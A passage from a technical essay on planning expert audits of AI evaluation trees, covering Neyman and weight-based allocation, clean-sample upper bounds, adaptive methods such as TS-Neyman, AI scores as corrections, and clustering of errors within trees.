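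| Equal | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 6.0 points | 51 |
| In proportion to Aₕ | 129 | 64 | 29 | 32 | 5.5 points | 43 |
| Neyman, adjusted for cost | 131 | 48 | 30 | 47 | 5.3 points | 40 |

Allocation by node count takes eight times as long as Neyman allocation because it leaves almost no audits for the roots. Using the weights removes most of that extra time, and also accounting for the standard deviations and costs saves only about three more hours.

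The adjustments for audit time and standard deviation partly cancel here, because leaves are the most reliable nodes as well as being quick to audit. An auditor who adjusted the weights only for audit time would need 46 hours, more than with the plain weights. Anyone who has good figures for audit times but none for error rates should therefore be careful about adjusting for time alone.

### When the result should be an upper bound

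Neyman's rule minimises the variance of an estimate, while many audits are meant to establish an upper bound. The difference matters most at a level the auditor expects to be nearly perfect. Suppose the auditor in the example assumes a root error rate of 0.1% instead of 4%. The standard deviation falls to 0.03, and the rule cuts root audits in the 40-hour plan from 47 to 10. That is sensible for an estimate if the assumption is true. But ten clean audits are compatible with a root error rate of up to 26%, so they could not show that the assumption was wrong.

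Choi and colleagues point out a similar difference for two-sided margins of error. For a fixed number of audits, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is narrowest when the audits are divided in proportion to the weights alone. Neyman allocation can be more precise, but it needs information about the standard deviations. If audits differ in cost, the same derivation as before shows that the Hoeffding margin is narrowest when the number of audits at level h is proportional to Aₕ/√cₕ.

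The upper bounds lead to two other rules for rare errors and clean samples. Both are new derivations that use standard steps and the same assumptions as the bounds in the previous section.

Consider first an auditor who wants a separate bound for each level and then adds them up. By the rule of three, nₕ clean audits bound a level's error rate at about k/nₕ. The constant k is 3 for a single 95% bound, and 4.4 when four bounds share the permitted 5% chance of error. The bound on the weighted total is then k × Σ Aₕ/nₕ. This has the same form as the variance, with Aₕ in place of Aₕ²Sₕ², so it is lowest when

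nₕ is proportional to √(Aₕ/cₕ).

The division no longer depends on the expected error rates. A level with four times the weight gets only twice as many audits, because every level needs a substantial number before its own bound becomes useful.

In the example, the shares are about 54%, 20%, 13% and 14%, close to those under Neyman allocation, partly by coincidence. When errors are rare, Sₕ is about √pₕ, and the two rules agree exactly if Aₕpₕ, the average number of verdict-changing errors per tree, is the same at every level. Here that average is about 0.02 at the three lower levels and 0.04 at the root, so Neyman allocation gives the roots a larger share.

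Under the joint bound derived earlier, which is about 3 times the largest value of Aₕ/nₕ, the best division is instead proportional to Aₕ, whatever the audits cost. Keeping the bound below a limit B requires at least 3Aₕ/B audits at every level h. More audits at an inexpensive level cannot make up for too few at an expensive one, because the bound depends only on the level with the largest Aₕ/nₕ.

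| Division of 40 hours, all samples clean | Leaves | Height 1 | Height 2 | Roots | Sum of separate bounds | Joint bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to node count | 414 | 41 | 6 | 2 | over 100% | 79% |
| Equal | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 68% | 24% |
| Neyman, adjusted for cost | 131 | 48 | 30 | 47 | 52% | 12% |
| In proportion to √(Aₕ/cₕ) | 141 | 52 | 34 | 36 | 51% | 11% |
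| In proportion to Aₕ | 129 | 64 | 29 | 32 | 52% | 9% |

The figures come from the exact binomial formulas and leave out decomposition errors. For the separate bounds, the last three divisions are almost equally good, but all give limits far too high to be useful. The joint bound from the same audits is four to six times lower. An auditor should therefore choose the type of bound before fine-tuning the division. To reach a limit of 5%, the joint bound requires 473 clean audits (239, 120, 54 and 60) and about 74 hours. Separate bounds require about 2,800 audits and 420 hours, even with their own best division.

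The evaluator in the example should fail such a test, because its true total of 9.8% is slightly above the 9.3% that 254 clean audits divided by weight would rule out. It almost certainly would fail, since it would produce 254 clean audits only about 4% of the time. When the samples contain errors, dividing by weight also lets the auditor add up the errors from all levels and use the ordinary binomial bound, as noted earlier.

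Audit time still affects the choice between kinds of audit. If the 473 audits were whole-subtree audits, they would take about 1,080 hours, including 780 for the 60 roots. But 59 whole-tree audits that find no errors are enough to bound the top-level error rate at 5%, including decomposition errors, so the joint bound is only worth using with local audits.

### Where the small-rate approximation fails

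Both rules approximate the bound from n clean audits as 3/n. This is accurate for 59 audits, where it gives 5.1% and the exact bound is 5.0%. For 10 audits it gives 30% instead of 26%, and for 2 audits it gives an impossible 150% instead of 78%. The rules are therefore unreliable when they leave a level with only a few audits, which can easily happen when the budget is small or an audit takes 13 hours.

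The approximation also exaggerates the danger of leaving a level with very little weight unaudited. The formula for separate bounds gives an infinite total if any level has no audits, but an error rate can't exceed 100%, so a level can't contribute more than its weight. If a rarely used type of node had a weight of 0.001, it could add at most 0.1 percentage points to the bound. An auditor could reasonably accept that and spend the time on other levels.

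With the exact formulas, cost also slightly affects the joint bound. In the 473-audit plan, the ideal adjustment is about one more leaf audit and one fewer above the leaves, which is too small to matter. The adjustment grows when the limit is loose enough to allow error rates of tens of percent at individual levels. In such cases, a computer can search whole-number plans and calculate the exact bound for each, which is safer than trusting either rule.

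### How much a better division saves

In the simulated audits of GPT-5.5 described earlier, Choi and colleagues grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. Nearly all of the improvement over equal allocation came from dividing the labels proportionally. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under ideal Neyman allocation. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, equal allocation would need about 690 labels to match the accuracy of 200 divided proportionally, while ideal Neyman allocation would need about 192. A simple random sample of 200 answers has a typical error of about 2.8 points.

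The small gain from the last step means that the standard deviations in the large groups can't have differed much. With equal costs, the variance is Σ WₕSₕ²/n under proportional allocation and (Σ WₕSₕ)²/n under Neyman allocation, where Wₕ is a group's share of all answers. The first is 1 + v² times the second, where v is the spread of the group standard deviations divided by their average, with each group weighted by its size. The factor was 1.04 in this experiment, so v was only about 0.2.

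Standard deviations change slowly with accuracy. A group with 50% correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one with 80% has 0.40. If these two groups were the same size, Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by only 1.2%. GPT-5.5's confidence scores also put most answers into a few groups, so even a large difference in one of the small groups could hardly affect the total.

Grouping nodes by the type of judgment might yield a larger gain. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates by type for Gandalf, an AI verifier that checks the work of other AI agents against lists of requirements. On 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 requirements, two bankers judged each requirement independently and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of the checks that compared a single figure with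 its source, 15.4% of those that traced a value across sheets or files, and 16.1% of those that concerned visual presentation.

Even so, these rates and the number of requirements of each type imply that Neyman allocation across the nine types would reduce the variance by only about 4% compared with proportional allocation. When errors are rare, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the error rate, so a type with three times the error rate gets only about 1.7 times as many audits per node. On a second set of tasks, managing schedules and messages, Gandalf's error rates had a tenfold range, from 1.3% to 13.6%, and the same calculation gives a reduction in variance of about 11%. That figure is rough because the 1.3% rate comes from two errors in 159 verdicts.

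The gain is large when most nodes are almost always right and the errors are concentrated in a small, recognisable group. In the earlier hypothetical, tables made up a tenth of the leaves, and the AI got 15% of them wrong but only 0.5% of the rest. Neyman allocation would devote 36% of the leaf audits to the tables and reduce the variance by 43% compared with proportional allocation by type. Differences in influence or audit time can increase the gain further. If one wrong table could overturn the final verdict while most other leaves hardly mattered, the tables should get a still larger share. Their greater weight would increase their share even if all the error rates were equal.

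The hardest type also depends on the evaluator. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 AI models judge whether research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements. On the coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 on requirements about tool use and at least 86 on the other three types. GPT-5.4 scored 89.7 on tool use and did worst on whether the agent had done the requested task, while GLM-5.1 did best on that type and worst on planning. A developer who replaces the model in an evaluation tree may therefore need to divide the audits differently.

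The allocation formula uses the share of all verdicts that are wrong, which depends on how often the requirements are actually met. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet requirements as if the two were equally common, so their scores cannot be used in the formula directly.

Unequal allocation can also increase error. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested it on existing human labels for 19 question-answering systems. The labels recorded whether the cited evidence supported each of a system's 1,000 answers. The researchers grouped each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score, then used the scores to predict how much the human labels would vary within each stratum. With 250 labels per system, allocating by these predictions did better than proportional allocation for 13 of the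 19 systems. The effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

The best and worst cases differed in whether the scores correctly predicted where the human labels varied. For the system that gained most, the human labels were identical within each of the five lowest strata, and the rule moved labels from there to strata where they were more useful. For the system that lost most, the answers in the highest stratum had scores close to 1, which implied almost no variation, but people had found only 77% of those answers supported. The rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, which by calculation increased its contribution to the variance more than sixfold.

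An AI evaluator that is confidently wrong about one type of passage could mislead an auditor in the same way. If the auditor uses the evaluator's confidence to decide where errors are rare, they will sample that type of passage least.

Even accurate predictions may reduce the error only slightly. On a set of 2,017 human preference judgments, Liu and colleagues calculated that the best possible allocation would have reduced the mean squared error by 11% compared with proportional allocation. The allocation based on scores from a Qwen model reduced it by 7%.

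Small departures from the best allocation increase the variance only slightly. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata*, citing Cochran, describes the optimum as quite flat. The variance formula implies that if a plan costs the same as the best one, and the ideal number of audits at every level is within 20% of the number made, the plan's variance is at most 4% above the minimum. The excess variance grows with the square of the discrepancy, so severely undersampling one level can increase the variance far more than many small inaccuracies.

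This makes a compromise attractive. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies mixtures of proportional and Neyman allocation for surveys of businesses, where the usual choice is halfway between the two, and proves that there is a flat region near the optimum. For an evaluation tree, the halfway mixture gives each level the average of its share under division by weight and its share under Neyman allocation. In the 40-hour example, this raises the variance by less than 2% over Neyman allocation, and the joint bound after clean samples is about 10%, compared with 12% under Neyman allocation and 9% under division by weight. The mixture also protects the estimate if the assumed error rates are wrong, because every level gets at least half the share its weight would give it.

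## Planning audits before the error rates are known

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of the results at each level, which depends on that level's error rate and so is unknown before the audits begin. The auditor can estimate the standard deviations from a *pilot*, a small first sample from every level, and divide the remaining audits accordingly. But when errors are rare, most pilots contain too few of them to give reliable estimates.

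In the 40-hour example, the error rates were 0.5% for leaves, 1% and 2% for the next two levels, and 4% for roots. At these rates, a pilot of ten audits per level finds no errors 47% of the time. Every estimated standard deviation is then zero, and Neyman's formula gives no answer. Another 41% of the time, all the errors fall on one level, and the formula assigns every remaining audit to it. If the other levels' pilots were clean only by luck, no later audits will correct their estimates. An estimate can also be far too high, since one error among ten leaves gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.30, about four times the true value.

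A larger pilot doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor needs 299 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at a level with a 1% error rate. If all 299 were clean, they would show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

### Avoiding an estimate of zero

The simplest protection is a minimum quota for every level, for example half of what it would get under division by weight. In the 40-hour plan, this reserves 65 leaf audits and 32, 15 and 16 at the levels above. These 128 audits take about 20 hours, leaving 20 to divide according to the results. But they would contain fewer than two errors on average, so even a pilot that uses half the budget gives little information about which level is worst.

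Auditors can also add imaginary results to the pilot. Choi and colleagues add half an error and one audit, so x errors in m audits give an estimated error rate of (x + ½)/(m + 1). Ten audits without an error then give a rate of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 0.21, while one error in ten gives 13.6% and 0.34. The level with the error gets about 1.6 times as many audits as it would after an error-free pilot. Without the imaginary results, it would get all of them. If every level has an error-free pilot of the same size, the division depends only on weights and costs.

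Real audits of an earlier evaluator can replace the imaginary ones, but with less weight than new audits because the new evaluator may differ. Suppose experts found 6 errors in 150 roots and 1 in 200 leaves, and the auditor counts each of these audits as a tenth of a new one. If ten audits of the new evaluator at each level then find no errors, the estimated standard deviations are 0.15 for roots and 0.06 for leaves. The plan still reflects the earlier difference between the levels, but a few new errors could change it.

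Someone without past data can assume the worst case, a standard deviation of 0.5 at every level. This assumption is reasonable for dividing the audits, since the division again depends only on weights and costs, but poor for choosing their total number. If the true error rate is 1%, it overstates both the variance and the required sample by a factor of about 25.

Before running a pilot, it is worth calculating how much time better estimates of the error rates could save. In the 40-hour example, even knowing the error rates exactly would save only about three hours compared with dividing the audits by weight. The potential saving is larger if the auditor suspects that a small group of nodes is difficult, like the table-reading leaves described earlier.

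### TS-Neyman

*TS-Neyman*, a June 2026 method by Morikawa and colleagues, updates the plan after every audit. TS stands for Thompson sampling, a way of making repeated decisions under uncertainty. The auditor draws one plausible set of facts at random, acts as if it were true, and uses the result to update which facts are plausible. The procedure, adapted to the top-level weights Aₕ and audit times cₕ, is as follows.

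1. Audit at least two nodes at every level.
2. For each level, combine a prior guess s₀² at the variance, which counts as ν₀ observations, with the sample variance sₕ² of the nₕ results so far. The combined estimate is (ν₀s₀² + (nₕ − 1)sₕ²)/(ν₀ + nₕ − 1).
3. Draw a random variance σ̃ₕ² for each level from a distribution based on this estimate (a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution), which narrows as nₕ grows.
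4. Calculate Aₕ²σ̃ₕ²/(cₕnₕ(nₕ + 1)), the reduction in variance per minute from one more audit if the drawn value were true.
5. Audit a random node at the level with the largest reduction, and go back to step 2.

Finding no errors in a level's first few audits no longer excludes it from further audits. With a prior guess of 0.25 that counts as two observations, ten audits without an error give an estimate of 0.045, and 90% of draws fall between 0.025 and 0.11. The draws for a rarely audited level remain widely spread, so one will eventually be high enough for the level to be audited again.

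Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial population of 100,000 items in five groups, with error rates from 2% to 35% and budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of Neyman allocation with known variances. The error was at most 14% higher for TS-Neyman and 36% to 49% higher for equal allocation. It was 4 to 38 times as high for a two-stage rule that treated the variances from a small pilot as exact, and 5 to 79 times as high for a rule that updated the sample variances after every label but did not adjust for their uncertainty.

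The results were similar on real data, a set of online comments that a classifier had labelled. The classifier's error rate ranged from 2.1% in the fifth of comments it was most confident about to 31.2% in the fifth it was least confident about. With 2,000 labels, the ideal rule assigned 703 to the least confident fifth, TS-Neyman assigned 695, and the rule without an allowance for uncertainty assigned 1,506. TS-Neyman's mean squared error was at most 8% above the ideal rule's, and for most budgets it was about 7% to 14% below that of equal allocation.

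These experiments give only limited support for using TS-Neyman in evaluation trees. Equal allocation was the only simple fixed plan they tested, and allocation by weight might have done nearly as well as TS-Neyman. They also included no error rates below 2%. In another test, starting with five or ten observations per group instead of two was enough to make the simpler updating rule work, but the outcomes were continuous, so even a few observations always showed some variation, whereas ten leaf audits usually show none. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that a rule that minimises the error of a single average may neglect small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend minimum quotas.

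### Confidence bounds after an adaptive plan

The usual estimate of a level's error rate, errors found divided by audits done, can be biased if the number of audits depends on their results. Suppose that 5% of the nodes at a level are wrong, and that an auditor checks ten, stops if all are right, and otherwise checks 90 more. The auditor reports a rate of zero 60% of the time. In the other cases, the 90 extra audits dilute the errors found in the first ten. The average reported rate is 2.3%, less than half the true rate.

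Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by using the second sample to estimate how many errors lie outside the pilot, then adding the errors the pilot found. The estimate is unbiased because, once the pilot is over, the second sample has a fixed size and is drawn at random from the remaining nodes. However, the pilot then adds very little precision at a large level and none to estimates about future trees. If the pilot used a fifth of the audits, the variance of such an estimate is 25% higher than with an ordinary sample of the same total size.

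An unbiased estimate can still have an unreliable interval. Liu and colleagues replayed evaluations of the 19 question-answering systems described earlier, with 250 human labels per system, 50 of them in a pilot that determined how the rest were allocated. The ordinary 95% intervals around the pooled estimates contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Intervals around an unbiased estimate, which fixed the pilot's weight in advance, contained it 85% to 93% of the time. The unbiased estimate's variance estimates were right on average, but their median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, so many intervals were too narrow. Morikawa and colleagues prove that TS-Neyman's pooled estimate becomes normally distributed as the number of audits grows without limit, but this doesn't guarantee reliable intervals from a few hundred audits when errors are rare.

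An auditor who needs an exact bound can calculate it from the second stage alone and use the pilot only for planning. Alternatively, the auditor can list the possible final sample sizes for each level in advance and divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With two possible sizes, bounding one level's error rate at 5% takes 72 clean audits instead of 59.

Zero-failure plans, in which the auditor claims a bound only if every audit is clean, need no such correction. Each choice of the next level is then based only on clean results, so the numbers of audits per level are the same as if the auditor had fixed them in advance. This also holds for TS-Neyman, because its random draws can't depend on errors that nobody has found. The joint bound derived earlier therefore remains valid, provided that the auditor doesn't claim it after finding an error. Adaptation brings no benefit, however,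 because clean results don't distinguish one level from another, so division by weight remains the best plan.

### AI scores as a guide to where experts should look

Before the first audit, the auditor can use automatic scores to plan the audits and select nodes. A score can be the evaluator's confidence in a verdict or a second AI model's estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong. The auditor can hide the scores from the experts so that the audits remain unassisted.

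Scores can be used to group the nodes, set each group's quota, or correct the final estimate. To measure the gain from each use separately, Liu and colleagues changed the quotas with the estimation method fixed, then changed the estimation method with the labels fixed. They measured the effect of grouping alone by comparing ten score groups, with labels in proportion to group size, against sampling without score groups. Leaving out the groups increased the mean squared error by 7% to 62% on data about which of two AI responses people preferred, and nearly tripled it for one question-answering system.

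Unequal quotas were much less dependable. Quotas based on predicted variation increased the error for 6 of the 19 question-answering systems and in four of the eight tests on preference data. Overconfident scores caused much of the problem. When the researchers made the AI's probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 cases, and when they made them less extreme, it fell in 20. If an auditor has no past audits showing that the scores predict where errors vary, proportional quotas within score groups are safer.

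Quotas learned from a pilot did worse than score-based quotas for all 19 question-answering systems when both used the pooled estimate. An even mixture of the two did better than score-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19, with a median reduction in error of 7%, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, the mixture helped in only one of eight tests. Selecting individual answers by score brought no consistent gain. The published method RobustASI did better than uniform sampling within its own procedure for 18 systems, but better than the simple proportional design for only four.

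Lower error in each estimate did not always lead to a better choice between systems. Score-based quotas identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas. A developer who uses audits to choose between evaluators should therefore test a sampling plan by how often it selects the right evaluator.

### AI scores as a correction to the estimate

Scores can also correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a second AI model estimates the probability of error for each of the 10,000 leaves in a set of trees, and these scores average 3%. Experts audit 200 of the leaves and find 5% wrong. The scores of those 200 average 4%, so the sample was harder than average. Subtracting the difference of one percentage point gives a corrected estimate of 4%. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are inaccurate, because the audits measure how far the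 scores are from the truth.

Liu and colleagues trace this method, *prediction-powered inference*, to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let ȳ be the share of errors among n audited nodes, s̄ₙ their average score, and s̄ the average score of all N nodes. The corrected estimate is

ȳ + b(s̄ − s̄ₙ),

where b determines the strength of the correction. It was 1 in the example. For a finished set of trees, the variance is (1 − n/N)Sₑ²/n, where Sₑ² is the variance among the nodes of the actual result (1 for wrong, 0 for right) minus b times the score. With the best b, Sₑ² equals σ²(1 − ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the audit results and ρ is the correlation between results and scores. For claims about future trees, the scored nodes are themselves a sample, and the variance becomes

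V = σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N].

The formula shows how many audits a second AI model can replace. Kim (2026) derives an equivalent formula from the statistics of missing data in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. If n\* human reviews would be enough without AI ratings, the number needed when AI rates N items is (1 − ρ²)/(1/n\* − ρ²/N), which never falls below n\*(1 − ρ²). For example, if n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, 2,000 AI ratings reduce the human reviews needed to 65, and more AI ratings cannot reduce them below 60. If ρ² is only 0.1, at least 180 human reviews are needed.

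The plan depends on a good estimate of ρ², and a small pilot can easily overestimate it. If ρ² is 0.4 rather than 0.7, the 65 reviews are only as informative as about 106 reviews without AI ratings, not 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. If the AI is less reliable on some types of item, assigning more human reviews to those types also helps, but in Kim's examples this reduced the total by at most 13%.

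Corrections add little if the scores have already been used to form the groups. Without score groups, a fitted correction reduced the error by 5% to 38% on the preference data of Liu and colleagues. With ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the human labels, would have reduced it by only 1% to 3%. Fitting a separate correction in each group increased the error by 3% to 9%, because each group had too few labels for a good fit.

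*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) stabilises such estimates by restricting the AI judge's error rates to a plausible range. The paper reports mean squared errors up to about 30% lower than those of the best alternative when the method also groups the items. But the method adds some bias, which makes it less suitable for a guaranteed upper bound.

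### Why an accurate judge may save nothing

A different method uses human labels only to measure how often an AI judge is wrong, then corrects the judge's verdicts on a large number of items. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of incorrect ones, and accepts q of all answers, then the true share of correct answers is

θ = (q − f)/(s − f).

Choi and colleagues tested when this takes fewer human labels than checking a simple random sample. Eight AI models judged one another's answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro with text questions and MMMU-Pro with images, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each test. Only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer.

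The comparison favoured the judges because it assumed unlimited free AI verdicts and the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for measuring the judge, without counting the human work of finding those answers. When Choi and colleagues added the price of the AI verdicts, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 for the best pair to $21.55 for the worst. At an assumed expert wage of $60 an hour, a 4-minute audit costs $4, which is above the threshold for four of the six pairs.

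Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct auditing. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would have been almost as accurate. The estimate depends on the gap s − f, and its variance grows with 1/(s − f)². A judge that approves everything has a gap of zero, so its verdicts provide no information.

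The 56 pairs do not test prediction-powered inference, which also uses the direct evidence about the error rate in the human labels. With the best b, it therefore never needs more labels than a simple random sample. But its benefit also shrinks as errors become rare. The next table shows the largest possible saving, ρ², for a hypothetical checker that flags 80% of wrong nodes and either 5% or 1% of correct ones.

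| Share of nodes wrong | Accuracy, 5% false alarms | Audits saved at most | Accuracy, 1% false alarms | Audits saved at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 87.5% | 58% | 89.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 46% | 97.1% | 69% |
| 1% | 94.9% | 10% | 98.8% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 1% | 99.0% | 6% |

As errors become rarer, the checker's accuracy rises, but most of its flags become false alarms and are little help in locating the errors. With a 1% error rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the method that Choi and colleagues tested would need almost nine times as many human labels as direct auditing, by their formula. Measuring how many errors the checker misses also requires wrong nodes, and experts would have to audit about 3,000 random nodes to find 30 of them.

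When an auditor is trying to certify a very low rate, all the audits may be clean. The results then don't vary, so the fitted b is zero and the correction disappears. The auditor has to return to the exact bound, which requires 299 clean audits for a 1% limit whatever the scores are. Sampling flagged and unflagged nodes separately doesn't lower that number, because the bound has to allow for the checker being wrong and the errors being among the unflagged nodes.

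Scores are much more useful for showing that an evaluator is bad than that it is good. In the example with a 1% error rate and 5% false alarms, about 14% of the flagged nodes are wrong. Auditing 20 of them gives a 95% chance of finding an error, while auditing random nodes would take 299 audits to reach the same chance. But if all 20 are clean, the auditor can conclude only that fewer than 14% of the flagged nodes are wrong, and learns nothing about the other 94% of the tree.

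## Audits drawn from the same tree are not independent

Most of the sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that finding one wrong node does not make another more likely. This is often false for nodes from the same tree, because they share a document. If a safety report is badly scanned or full of unfamiliar terms, the evaluator may get many of its passages wrong and then get nearly every passage of the next report right. How much this matters depends on whether the auditor is drawing conclusions about one finished tree or about future ones.

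### One finished tree and future trees

For a finished tree, the bound holds however the errors cluster, as long as the auditor picks the nodes at random. In the book-sized tree, the 51 clean audits rule out 10 or more wrong leaves whether the errors are scattered through the book or all in one chapter.

The auditor has to pick the leaves individually. Suppose that each of the 20 nodes at height 1 has ten leaves, and that the auditor saves time by choosing five of these nodes at random and checking every leaf beneath them. If the only wrong leaves are the ten beneath one node, this sample of 50 leaves misses all ten 75% of the time. Fifty leaves chosen individually at random would miss all ten only 5.2% of the time.

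Randomly selecting leaves within one tree is not enough to estimate an evaluator's error rate on future trees. Suppose an evaluator gets every leaf wrong in 5% of trees and every leaf right in the rest, for a node error rate of 5%. Auditing 59 leaves from one tree then provides no more information than auditing one leaf, and finds no errors 95% of the time. Auditing one leaf from each of 59 trees finds no errors only 4.8% of the time.

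Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, make the same distinction for economics. They argue that clustering is in essence a design problem. An adjustment is justified if the researcher first samples clusters and then units within them, because the population contains clusters that the sample does not. For an auditor, each tree is a cluster, and the trees of future documents are the clusters missing from the sample.

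### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly errors cluster. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, define it for health surveys as

ρ = σ² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the overall rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rate from cluster to cluster. For evaluation trees, ρ is 0 if every tree has the same error rate and 1 if each tree is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With an overall error rate of 5%, a ρ of 0.1 means that the trees' own rates have a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. Once an expert has found one wrong node, the chance that another random node from that tree is wrong rises from 5% to 14.5%.

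The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If experts audit m nodes in each tree, it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 10 nodes per tree and ρ = 0.1, D is 1.9. Matching the precision of a simple random sample of 59 audits therefore takes 59 × 1.9, or about 112, audits.

This adjustment is only rough for a zero-failure plan. The design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, but the plan depends on the chance that the whole sample has no errors, which can differ between evaluators with the same p and ρ. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, instead calculate the risks of acceptance sampling with a *beta-binomial* model, in which the clusters' error rates follow a beta distribution. The next table compares the design effect with this model and with the least favourable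 pattern for the same p and ρ, in which 34% of trees have an error rate of 14.5% and the others have no errors. The figures are new calculations for ruling out a 5% node error rate with 95% confidence, assuming ρ = 0.1 and the same number of audits in every tree.

| Nodes audited per tree | Design effect | Beta-binomial model | Least favourable pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59 trees, 59 audits | 59 trees, 59 audits | 59 trees, 59 audits |
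| 5 | 17 trees, 85 audits | 15 trees, 75 audits | 15 trees, 75 audits |
| 10 | 12 trees, 120 audits | 9 trees, 90 audits | 10 trees, 100 audits |
| 50 | 7 trees, 350 audits | 4 trees, 200 audits | 8 trees, 400 audits |

The design effect overstates the number of audits needed when there are 5 or 10 nodes per tree, but it can understate the number when many nodes come from few trees. If ρ is 0.01, the formula allows the auditor to take all the nodes from one tree, provided there are at least 143. But if 84% of trees have an error rate of about 6% and the rest have no errors, p and ρ are the same, yet a single tree passes 16% of the time, more than three times the permitted risk.

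An auditor also cannot estimate ρ from a clean sample, because there are no errors to check for clustering. Even when a sample contains some errors, estimates from a few clusters are poor. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues simulated samples of five items from each of four clusters, with a true error rate of 5% and a true ρ of 0.2. The usual estimator gave a result in only 52% of the simulations, and its estimates averaged 0.10.

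Auditors can avoid the problem by sampling enough trees. If they audit at least one random node in each of 59 randomly chosen trees and find no errors, they can rule out a 5% node error rate whatever ρ is. Auditing more nodes from the same trees can only make a bad evaluator more likely to fail.

### Plausible values of ρ

Published figures for related data suggest that a ρ of 0.1 is not an extreme assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that allow for clustering when benchmark questions share a passage or are translations of one another. For Anthropic's models, these were 1.1 times the ordinary standard errors on the reading test RACE-H, 1.9 times on MGSM, which poses each mathematics problem in several languages, and 3 times on the reading test DROP. If each test's clusters were equal in size, these ratios would imply ρ values of about 0.1,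 0.3 and 0.5. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found values from 0.08 to 0.16 for three measures of AI agents' behaviour in sessions on the same software repository.

None of these figures describes the errors of judgments within an evaluation tree, so 0.1 remains an assumption here. A value from one evaluator also may not apply to another. Planners often assume that either ρ or σ stays constant as the overall rate changes. Hund and colleagues compared both assumptions with vaccination surveys, and neither seemed to fit the data.

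Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem for small audits. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using them to compute confidence intervals from fewer than a few hundred data points. When an audit finds no errors, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero.

### How many nodes to take from each tree

Auditing several nodes per tree can still save time when the audits share some of the work. In *two-stage sampling*, the auditor picks trees at random, then nodes within each one. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* describes how clustering reduces costs but increases variances.

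Let s be the time an expert spends once per tree, for instance on learning a document's terminology, and c the additional time per node. Auditing m nodes in each of k trees takes k(s + mc), and the variance of the estimated error rate is p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/(km). To find the best m, the auditor can minimise the product of the two, in which k cancels out:

p(1 − p) × [s(1 − ρ)/m + mcρ + sρ + c(1 − ρ)].

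Only the first two terms in the brackets depend on m. One falls as m grows and the other rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √((s/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

The formula also works for smaller clusters, such as several judgments about one passage. In the book experiment, Wu and colleagues typically asked a labeler for three comparisons of summaries of the same passage. This reduced the reading time per comparison from 2.5 minutes to about 0.8, but also led to what they call "higher correlations in the collected data", whose size they don't report. With s = 2.5, c = 1.5 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the formula gives 2.6 judgments per passage, so three is close to the best choice.

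Auditing three judgments per passage instead of one reduces the time per judgment from 4 minutes to 2.3, or by 42%. But with ρ = 0.2 the design effect is 1.4, so it takes about 3.3 minutes to get as much information as one independent judgment provides, a saving of only 18%. If ρ is above 0.36, auditing three judgments per passage takes longer than auditing one for the same information.

Suppose an expert auditing a tree needs 15 minutes to get to know the document and then 4 minutes per leaf. With ρ = 0.1, it is best to audit about six leaves per tree. With no shared work, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one node per tree. Local audits often come close to this case because the expert needs only the node's own inputs. A developer with a large archive of past trees should therefore usually take each local audit from a different tree. The earlier 294-audit plan, which divides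 audits among the levels by weight, would then use 294 trees, and correlation within trees would not affect its bound.

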